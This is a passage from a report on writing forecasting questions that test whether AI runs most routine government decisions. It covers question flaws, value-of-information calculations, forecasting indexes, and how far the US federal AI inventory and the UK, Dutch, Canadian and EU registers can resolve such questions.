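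*Underspecification* means that the criteria don't cover something that could easily happen. For example, a question might resolve "yes" if the national auditor finds that software decides most cases at the welfare agency. But the auditor might report that software decides most housing cases and few disability cases, without giving a total.

*Spurious resolution* occurs when an event meets the wording of a question but not its intention. The Dictionary gives the example of a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat, which would resolve a question about deaths in the South China Sea. "Will a government appoint an AI system as a minister?" has the same flaw. Albania has appointed one called Diella, which was already a chatbot helping citizens with online services, according to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*. The title of minister does not show that any decision moved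 from a person to the software. Kazakhstan's AI board member could cause the same problem for a question about companies.

A *trivial pathway* is a cause that determines a question's answer but is unrelated to the claim being tested. The Dictionary's example is a question about when software will beat humans at the game Angry Birds, where the answer depended mainly on whether anyone capable worked on it. Similarly, if a question requires an official report on automated visa decisions that the ministry may not have the money to produce, forecasters would do better to study the ministry's budget than its software.

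The Dictionary calls a badly set threshold *failed parameter tuning*. The answer to "Will software decide 100 per cent of parking fines?" depends on a few unusual cases, while "more than 1 per cent?" may already have an answer. A threshold distinguishes best between forecasters when they are unsure whether the figure will be above or below it. If nobody knows where to set the threshold, the question's author can ask about 25, 50 and 75 per cent separately, or ask forecasters to predict the percentage.

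*Bad incentives* make the best-scoring answer differ from the honest one. Forecasters asked whether the world will end do best by giving the lowest probability allowed, because they can't collect a reward if it does. A ministry would have a milder version of this problem if it asked its caseworkers whether software will replace them by 2030 and paid the prize only to those still on the staff, since nobody would gain by forecasting "yes".

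### Proposals for measuring lost human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradual advances in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states without any sudden takeover. One indicator it proposes is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. This is highly relevant, but "primarily" is as hard to define as "run" in this report's example claim.

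*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) proposes a formula for an Autonomy Index that runs from 0, where software only supports human decisions, to 1, where it acts and modifies itself without continuous human intervention. One component is the share of operational decisions carried out without human override. The Catalan prisons would score about 0.95 on that component, no matter how carefully their staff examined each case.

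The most developed proposal is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. Moon and Boudreaux observe that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they borrow a concept from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. If a caseworker and a supervisor must both sign a refusal, the minimal coalition is two people. If software replaces the supervisor, the coalition is one person and one program, and if software can refuse alone, it is one program.

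Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement is enough to make a decision) are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They also note that people can keep their votes but lose influence if AI systems shape which options reach them, which a count of signatures would miss. An outsider can learn from the rulebook who must sign, but evidence of who influences the decision is harder to get, because a caseworker who approves everything is still in the coalition on paper.

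*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may still get exactly the program they want. The post suggests adding interviews and testing human overseers with planted errors. One reader replied that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect, and miss the institutional reasons, such as fear of liability, why people don't act on problems they notice.

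### Value of information

An indicator can pass all four tests and still be uninformative because everyone already knows the answer. A question's *value of information* is how much its answer should change one's belief in a larger claim, averaged over the possible answers.

Call the larger claim U and a "yes" on the indicator c. A forecaster states three probabilities: P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), which is the probability of U if the indicator comes out "yes". The belief after a "no" follows from these, because the two possible beliefs must average out to the present one:

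P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The next step is to measure the size of each change. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a change of belief from *b* to *a* it is

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

and the value of information is the average over both answers:

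VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

Dividing this by the value of learning U itself gives a percentage of the maximum, where 100 per cent means the indicator settles the claim.

To use the formula on the running claim, somebody has to give the claim a definite meaning. Let U be "in 2031, most members of a named panel of auditors will agree that software decided most routine cases in this government", and suppose a forecaster gives it a probability of 0.30. The other probabilities in this table are invented too:

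| Indicator | Chance of "yes" | Belief in U after "yes" | Belief in U after "no" | Percentage of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of first decisions on benefits are fully automated | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Parliament abolishes the right to a human decision | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.6% |
| The government's AI inventory gets longer | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.4% |

Abolishing the right to a human decision would almost settle the question, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster expects to learn little from watching for it. A longer inventory is likely but would hardly change anyone's mind. The benefits figure is valuable because the result is uncertain and would matter either way. These values depend on one forecaster's beliefs, so a forecaster who is wrong about what an indicator means will also be wrong about its value.

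### Conditional trees

In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to look for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that earlier forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance.

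The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would raise that estimate a lot and were each at least 10 per cent likely by a certain date. Linking such events from one date to the next produces a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how the probability changes if an event happens. The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each one that passed the screening.

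Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison scored higher than all ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The comparison somewhat favoured the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had helped to screen them, while the researchers had picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The result is still good evidence that it helps to search for informative questions.

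The 2030 question that scored highest with both experts and superforecasters is close to the running claim's subject. It resolves "yes" if AI systems in some country do any of five things, such as keeping 1 per cent of the population from their money for a year, stopping 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for three months. Its average score among superforecasters was 3.55 per cent of the maximum, but most of that came from one person, who gave the event a probability of 0.5 per cent and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. Without this person's answer, the average score would be about 0.5 per cent of the maximum.

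The question also shows how writing criteria for an idea can change it. The expert who proposed it meant people losing control of their own lives, with serious harm and an inadequate response. The criteria have precise thresholds but include neither the harm nor the response. One of the five conditions is that AI restricts access to lawful parts of the internet for more than 10 per cent of a population for three months. An AI age check that keeps children off social media might meet that condition.

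An indicator's value depends on the larger claim being tested, so writers of questions about institutions cannot simply borrow these ratings. A question about companies letting AI do their purchasing scored only 0.02 per cent of the maximum with the superforecasters, presumably because buying supplies has little to do with extinction. A version about government purchasing would be much more useful for testing the running claim. The experts ranked the purchasing question second among those for 2030, although the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half of the first screening. Only four experts rated it, so this is weak evidence that a quick screening can discard good questions.

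The full procedure takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions in future. They also found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. An interviewer working on the running claim should push for the duller events, such as a tax office no longer replacing assessors who retire.

### How much one question can settle

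The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether good indicators could reduce disagreement between two opposed groups. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 "adversarial collaboration" between 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most.

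The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The researchers calculated that one of the best questions, when it resolved, would close 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair, or about 5 per cent of the gap. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI did not produce strong questions.

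The Institute gives a general reason to expect this. If a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Waiting to see whether an event happens will settle a disagreement about how likely it is, but not one about what it would mean. Two observers who disagree about whether a four-second glance counts as a human decision have the second kind of disagreement, and they can resolve it only by agreeing on a definition. Once they have, an indicator should settle more of the running claim than of a claim about 2100, because the evidence and the running claim refer to the same year.

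### Indexes and broad scenarios

If no single indicator is enough, a question writer can combine several into an *index*. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains how Metaculus does this for questions such as how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. At a workshop in November 2024, participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, and each chose three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed these to eight questions, each covering one aspect of readiness, and set the weights by giving each participant ten points to distribute. Two questions tied for the highest weight, one on whether a law would require AI companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other on whether there would be a public list of AI safety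 incidents.

The index is a weighted average of forecasts on a scale from −100 to 100. Under the simplest formula that fits this description, a question scores 100 if the favourable answer is certain, 0 at even odds and −100 if the unfavourable answer is certain. The choice of weights can change the sign of the index, as three invented questions about the running claim show. Suppose forecasters give a 90 per cent chance that the law will allow full automation of most decision types (80 points), a 30 per cent chance that the automated share will pass half (−40), and a 20 per cent chance that officials will override fewer than one recommendation in fifty (−60). With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 16 and the claim looks more likely than not, but with equal weights the index is −7.

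Hickman accepts that authors may choose weights by value of information or by feel, and hopes that readers will disagree with their choices. An index is therefore useful for debate, but it is a poor way to decide who was right unless both sides fix the weights in advance. Adding more indicators does not remove the problem. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes an index of countries' exposure to AI-related threats to democracy that draws on 117 indicators, and someone still had to decide how to weight them.

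Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* has not yet been tested, because its questions are about the world in 2030. In July 2026 Metaculus still listed it, with eight questions, alongside a 21-question index on how fast society adopts AI and a 40-question index on threats to US democracy. Its page listed a question about a global treaty to share the benefits of AI as still to come.

CSET had tried a more cautious method on its forecasting platform, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, described three scenarios for 2025, broke them into predictors such as rising tension between the US and China, and found metrics for each predictor. They then compared the crowd's forecast for a metric with a projection of its past trend:

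Trend departure = (forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval

Comparing an indicator with its past trend suits this claim well, because governments have been automating decisions for decades. If the share of an agency's decisions that are automated has risen by two percentage points a year since 2010, another two-point rise in 2027 is not evidence of anything new, but a ten-point rise would be.

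The choice of weights also affected this result. The four metrics for US–China tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.6 with equal weights. Giving half the weight to trade and a tenth to Chinese flights into Japanese airspace raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not then calculate a score for each scenario, because with so few metrics a second round of weighting would have magnified the errors.

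Forecasters predicted the metrics fairly well. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* found that the crowd's average error on the first 16 metrics to resolve was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the trend projection. The sample is small, and some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting. Accurate forecasts of trade and visas also don't prove that these were the right measures of tension. According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the US government, in January 2022.

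### Six indicators for the running claim

None of the six indicators in the table rates high on every test. The automated share is the best choice for the main question, provided the author fixes the list of decisions and their mix in advance. It works best with the planted-error test, which detects officials who approve everything, but an auditor would have to agree to run that test and publish the results. A count of legal permissions is public and hard to fake, and can serve as an early sign, although agencies may never use the powers they receive. Caseworker hours can also fall because of budget cuts or outsourcing, and override rates can also fall because the software has improved. A count of use cases belongs in the background note, since an agency can raise it by listing one system as three.

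The ratings are judgements about a typical national government, and "high" is always the better result.

| Indicator | Moves with the claim | Unaffected by other causes | Costly to manipulate | Likely to be public for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listed first decisions that take effect without an official acting on the case | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Share of planted false recommendations that officials accept | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
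| Number of listed decision types that the law lets software settle alone | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Caseworker hours per 1,000 listed decisions | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Override rate on software recommendations | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Number of use cases in the AI inventory | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

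## What the US federal AI inventory can and cannot settle

An *AI inventory* is a list of the AI systems a government says it uses. Each entry is a *use case*, meaning one application of AI to one purpose, whatever its size. The number of use cases has the lowest ratings of the six indicators for the running claim. Forecasters are still likely to use it because the US government publishes its inventory every year as a free spreadsheet. The US inventory can't show whether AI runs most routine governance, but it can settle some narrower questions if they name the exact file and column.

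### Who has to report

An executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act requires inventories only until early 2028, so a question about 2030 can't rely on them unless Congress extends the requirement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, decides the details and issues reporting instructions for each edition. OMB replaced its general policy on agencies' use of AI in April 2025.

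OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires every agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to report its uses of AI. The reports leave out AI in national security systems. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to build a tool for the agency, it already influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to put the result into operation. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so. Agencies send OMB a full list and publish a version without the details that disclosure law lets them withhold, but they may not withhold anything just to avoid embarrassment.

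An entry has up to 23 general fields. The agency fills some from a menu, such as the stage of development, the topic area and whether the use is high-impact. In others, it describes in its own words the problem the AI should solve and the AI's output. Other fields cover the vendor, the training data and the use of personal information. No field records how often anyone uses the system.

A use case is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Once such a system is fully deployed, the agency must complete nine more fields on safeguards such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

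### What the 2025 edition contains

OMB published the combined 2025 edition on GitHub in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the total as 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's high-impact entries include a tool that summarises clinical data, a voice bot for its call centres and a program that detects unusual behaviour on its computer network. None of these three obviously decides a veteran's claim.

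Most entries in the inventory have little to do with decisions about citizens. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, lists 758 entries on science, 424 on administration, 394 on information technology, 285 on law enforcement and 272 on health. Only 56 are about processing benefits, the topic closest to the running claim, and another 150 are about delivering services. These counts are probably too low, because agencies left the topic blank in many entries.

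The stage of development matters even more to a forecaster, since fewer than a third of the entries describe systems that agencies reported as deployed:

| Stage | Meaning | Entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or buying the system | 1,479 |
| Pilot | The agency is testing it on a limited scale | 440 |
| Deployed | The agency has authorised it or is using it in its work | 1,040 |
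| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since dropped it | 314 |
| Blank | The entry gives no stage | 338 |

Agencies must list a retired system once more before removing it, so the total of 3,611 includes 314 systems that they had already retired. If agencies retired many systems at once, the total would not fall until a year later.

The blank entries can also cause confusion. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) reports over 1,800 deployed or piloted systems, but the table's rows for those two categories add up to only 1,480. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes the blanks, which would bring the total to 1,818.

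The number of agencies also varies by source. AI Analytics finds 41 in the file, as does *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings. The other 15 may have submitted a notice that they use no AI, or only a list of common office tools. A question about how many agencies use AI should count those with at least one row in the file.

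### Did the total double?

Suppose someone had asked in January 2025, "Will the 2025 edition list at least twice as many use cases as the 2024 edition?" The question has a date and an official source, but the answer depends on which of two totals for 2024 is used. Government Executive uses 1,757, which makes the growth 105 per cent and the answer yes, while Brookings finds growth of 69 per cent, which would make it no.

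The difference comes from late additions. Agencies' 2024 lists were due on 16 December 2024, but OMB accepted updates to its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* on a rolling basis, and by 23 January 2025 the total was 2,133. The 2025 total of 3,611 is more than twice the earlier count (3,514) but less than twice the later one (4,266). Smith's article describes the 2025 total as more than double the previous year's, which is true only of the earlier count, but then gives the previous year's total as roughly 2,133.

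The author could have avoided doubt about the starting figure by asking whether the 2025 edition would list at least 4,266 use cases. If the comparison with 2024 matters, the question should name a dated copy of the file. Data Rescue Project's *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), for example, holds the 2024 files as downloaded on 21 February 2025.

The 2025 files have also changed since publication. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first released its list on 10 February 2026, but its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* now has versions dated 7 April and 4 May. OMB last updated the combined file on 14 April, so EPA's newest version is more recent than OMB's. If a question refers only to "the 2025 inventory", the resolver has to choose which version to use.

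### Growth that comes from the rules

NASA reported 18 AI use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025. It had started to include research and development projects, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a NASA spokeswoman as saying there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or its actual use of AI. A forecaster who saw only the two counts might conclude that NASA had transformed the way it works.

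A year earlier, a change in the same rules had the opposite effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 11 agencies' inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance clarified the definition of research and development. Energy's total then rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. Without NASA in either year, growth across the government is 51 per cent instead of 69, and Energy accounts for almost a quarter of that remaining growth.

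Another rule keeps common commercial tools out of the main file. The 2025 guidance names 20 everyday uses of AI, such as drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and sorting email. Agencies certify these uses on a separate form and don't need to report them individually unless they are high-impact. A department could therefore give a chatbot to its whole staff without adding a row to the main file. In April 2026, OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

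Agencies differ in which AI uses they list in the main file. Government Executive found 102 entries there that run on versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Some are presumably specialised uses that belong there, but two agencies with the same software could still report very different numbers of uses.

The options agencies choose from have also changed. Agencies chose from five stages of development in 2024 and four in 2025. The most common topic in 2024 was "mission-enabling", a broad category for internal support that OMB has since split up. Anyone comparing stages or topics across the two editions has to decide which old categories match which new ones, and should publish that decision before seeing the result.

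### The high-impact label

In the inventory, the high-impact label comes closest to the running claim because it is about decisions that affect people, but it is easy to miscount. One menu option, "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", is for uses that OMB's policy presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. AI Analytics warns that a text search for "high-impact" also catches these 110 entries, which raises the count from 445 to 555. A question with a threshold of 500 would then wrongly resolve "yes".

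The high-impact label also replaced the 2024 labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which agencies applied to uses that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes. In 2024, 351 entries (16.5 per cent) had one of these labels, compared with 445 high-impact entries (12.3 per cent) in 2025. The number of consequential uses rose but their share fell, partly because of NASA's research projects. A writer who asks whether AI is becoming "more involved in important decisions" therefore has to specify whether the question is about the number or the share.

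Brookings matched entries in the two editions by agency and name to try to separate the change of label from changes in use. Of the 207 matched entries that had one of the old labels, agencies marked 175 high-impact in 2025 and downgraded 32, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight entries gained a label for the first time. Most of the labels therefore carried over to the new rules, at least among systems that kept the same name.

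Offices interpret "principal basis" differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. The Department of Justice appears to list PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, twice, with one office calling it high-impact and another not. At the Department of Health and Human Services, only two of 447 use cases are labeled high-impact.

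Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, but easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. Resolvers would have similar trouble applying the word "strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling.

Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because it creates work. They had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases by removing the label. Some of these changes may have been justified. But a forecaster who expected a lower count because of the added work would have been predicting how agencies respond to the requirements rather than how they use AI.

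Official interpretations of "high-impact" are still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in a memo that AI tools which support the evaluation of job applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If agencies follow this advice, the next edition of the inventory could contain fewer high-impact entries even if software has more influence on who gets a federal job.

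Even a consistently applied label would not identify fully automated decisions, because an official may read every file and still use a score as a principal basis for the decision.

### Missing and inconsistent entries

The best evidence on how complete the inventory is comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because auditors could compare its public list with its internal one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, reports that the agency had 107 use cases in its internal inventory in 2024 but published only 49. Most of this gap is legal, since agencies may withhold sensitive uses and exempt research, but outsiders still saw fewer than half of the entries.

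Some systems were missing from the internal list too. The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases, and none was in the inventory in June 2025. Officials in charge of a contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, said they hadn't known the company used AI. GAO also found that the procurement office had not reviewed all of its existing contracts for AI, so other systems may be missing.

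Use cases were often listed late, which makes growth look faster than it was. The IRS's list grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but that increase included both new AI and AI the agency found it already had. The IRS had started 43 use cases before August 2022 that did not appear on its internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, which it began work on in November 2022, was not listed until June 2025.

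GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries on the June 2025 list. More than a quarter of all use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or stage. One entry covered three uses, in different parts of the agency, of a model that helps select tax returns for audit. IRS officials replied that the three had a similar goal and belonged together. Counting them separately would add two to the total, and either count is defensible. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, so the quality of the data also depends on the agency's budget.

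The IRS's figures can't be applied to the whole government, because it is one agency and its secrecy rules are stricter than most. But problems elsewhere suggest that it isn't a rare exception. An earlier government-wide review by GAO recommended that fifteen agencies correct or complete their inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026. That September, the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot that flags possibly fraudulent pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers did not.

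Brookings found similar inconsistencies across the government. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Some entered the same tool separately for each office. Several large agencies, including the Department of State and the Department of Health and Human Services, gave their 2025 entries no unique identifiers, so a renamed system looks like one system that was retired and another that was added.

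OMB requires agencies to fill in the safeguard fields only for fully deployed systems, so an agency may leave them blank for a system it is still building. AI Analytics reports that about 71 per cent of the 445 high-impact entries have nothing in these fields, and that only 16 list an established way to appeal. Brookings counts only deployed high-impact systems and finds that more than 85 per cent lack some required information, treating "in process" as missing. The Brookings figure is the better measure of compliance, although a blank field doesn't prove that the agency skipped the safeguard.

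### No entry has a volume

Even without errors, the inventory would not show how much of the government's work AI does, because it counts use cases rather than decisions. Suppose one agency lists a single use case, a program that settles 900,000 of the agency's 1,000,000 claims a year without an official. Another lists 40 use cases that help staff search documents, but its officials decide every claim themselves. The second agency has 40 times as many entries, although AI settles 90 per cent of claims at the first and none at the second.

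To calculate the share of decisions that software made, a resolver needs the number it made and the total, and the inventory has neither. The date field shows when a system's operation or pilot began, and the output field may show that it produces a score, a summary or a recommendation. An agency doesn't have to report how many cases the system handled, or how many of its recommendations officials changed.

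A few agencies publish figures that come closer to measuring how much AI is used. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes estimated numbers of licences in its separate list of common tools. A licence count gives some idea of how many people could use a tool, but not how many do, how often, or for what.

Combining the inventory with other statistics doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster could look up how many disability claims the Social Security Administration decides and find an inventory entry for a tool that reads medical records. But without knowing how many claims went through the tool, or what officials did with its output, the forecaster could defend almost any estimate of AI's share of the decisions.

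### Two questions it can settle

By early December 2026, OMB appeared to have released neither public reporting instructions nor data for a 2026 edition. Agencies may still have internal instructions, as they did for the 2025 edition. FedScoop obtained that guidance, which was dated June 2025 and set a deadline of 2 December for public release. The government shutdown that autumn delayed this to 28 January 2026, and the combined file took until April. NASA's *AI Inventory* mentions a submission "for 2026", but this may be the 2025 edition labelled by its year of publication. A question should therefore identify the edition by the title OMB gives it and allow several months for delays.

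The first question counts systems in use, and so avoids both the retired entries and the plans that may come to nothing:

**Will the 2026 US federal AI inventory list at least 1,560 deployed use cases?** Forecasts close on 31 December 2026. The question resolves from the combined CSV file that OMB publishes under the title of the 2026 inventory on its GitHub account, "ombegov", as the file stands at 12:00 UTC on 30 September 2027. If there is no such file by then, or it has no "Stage of Development" column, the resolver annuls the question. Otherwise, the resolver counts every row whose answer in that column is "deployed", regardless of capitalization. Blank rows do not count.

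The threshold is 1,560 deployed systems, 50 per cent above the 1,040 in the 2025 edition. Filling in the stage for the 338 entries that leave it blank could not produce a "yes" on its own, because it would raise the count to 1,378 at most. Forecasts close early because agencies post their own lists before OMB combines them, and anyone could add those up. A "yes" would be only weak evidence for the running claim, because the new systems might all do technical tasks such as scheduling telescopes.

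The second question looks at one agency that makes a large number of routine decisions about pensions and disability benefits:

> **Will the Social Security Administration list at least 12 high-impact use cases in the 2026 US federal AI inventory?** The file, closing date and annulment terms are the same as in the first question. This question resolves yes if at least 12 rows have the Social Security Administration in the "Agency" column and "high-impact" in the "Is the AI use case high-impact?" column, at any stage of development. Rows marked "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" or "not high-impact" do not count.

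The agency listed nine high-impact use cases among its 33 entries in 2025, and nine rights- or safety-impacting ones among 23 in 2024. Limiting the question to one agency excludes NASA's research projects and the 215 entries from Veterans Affairs. The answer will still depend partly on how officials interpret "principal basis", so the background note should state that forecasters are predicting how officials will label the technology as well as the technology itself.

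### One question it cannot settle

> **Will AI make more than half of the Social Security Administration's first decisions on disability claims in 2030?**

This is much closer to what people mean by the running claim, but the inventory has no column that would answer it, even after the author defines "AI" and "make". Whether the agency lists one relevant system or fifty, the share could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

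OMB could fix this by adding two fields to the inventory for deployed high-impact systems. One would give the number of cases the system handled during the year, and the other the number in which the result took effect without an official acting on the case. Adding up the second number across an agency's systems and dividing by the agency's total first decisions would give the share that took effect without an official acting, as long as no case went through two systems.

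## Registers and decision statistics outside the US federal government

Britain, the Netherlands and Canada also publish lists of the AI systems their governments use, and the European Union is preparing one. Like the US inventory, these registers count systems rather than decisions, so they can't show what share of decisions software makes. Official decision statistics can show this, but they are harder to find. They matter because, according to a Swedish audit, software was already making most decisions at 13 agencies in 2019 without any AI.

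### Who has to report

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that public bodies fill in and publish for each algorithmic tool. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) makes it compulsory for central government departments and for those of their agencies that serve the public. They must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public, once it reaches the pilot stage. Software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if a department uses it on application forms, since misreadings could affect who succeeds, but probably not if staff use it to digitise an archive. These rules exclude most of the internal tools and research projects in the US inventory, so the UK list is shorter and more relevant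 to the running claim.

The UK requirement is a policy, not a law. The government enforces it through spending controls, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). A team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for a tool, so a tool that needs no new money might avoid this check.

Dutch public bodies have no legal duty to register their algorithms. In September 2025 the state secretary for the interior told parliament in a letter that it was too early for such a duty (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The Dutch register is broader than the UK's because municipalities, provinces and water authorities take part and it covers systems that follow fixed rules. One entry in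 the Algorithm Register describes a decision tree of written rules that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first.

Canada launched a trial version of its federal AI register in November 2025. The register draws on data the government already had, which departments then checked (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Since 2019, Canada has also required federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which considers a system's likely effects on rights and fairness.

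The EU database will list high-risk AI systems in areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to register these systems before putting them into use. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that providers will have to register even systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk category. Most obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the amendments did not delay the duty to register, which is in a separate article, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026). The database should open in the second half of 2027, and questions about its contents cannot be resolved until then.

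| Register | Who must report | Latest count | Information about the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (ATRS) | Central departments and their agencies that serve the public | 136 records, 2026 | A description of human oversight |
| Netherlands | Nobody by law, but ministries have made promises to parliament | 1,450 entries, June 2026 | A text field on human intervention |
| Canada | The government compiled it from existing data | 409 systems, November 2025 | No separate field |
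| EU | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Not yet open | None yet |

### Why the counts change

Two British ministers gave Parliament totals for published algorithmic transparency records that are hard to reconcile. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, put the number at over 70 in July 2025, and Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put it at over 36 in November. The total is unlikely to have halved, because departments are supposed to mark the record of a retired tool as "retired" rather than delete it. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025), a post on the government's data blog, had also reported 59 records in May. The November figure was probably out of date, although "over 36" is literally true of 70. A question that asked whether the UK had at least 60 records and named "the latest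 ministerial answer" as its source would have resolved "yes" in July and might have resolved "no" in November.

The number of UK records then rose quickly. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 in 2026, and Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 from 73 public bodies. Much of this growth came from the government's promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March 2025. The newer records therefore include tools that were already in use, so the growth doesn't show how fast departments adopted AI.

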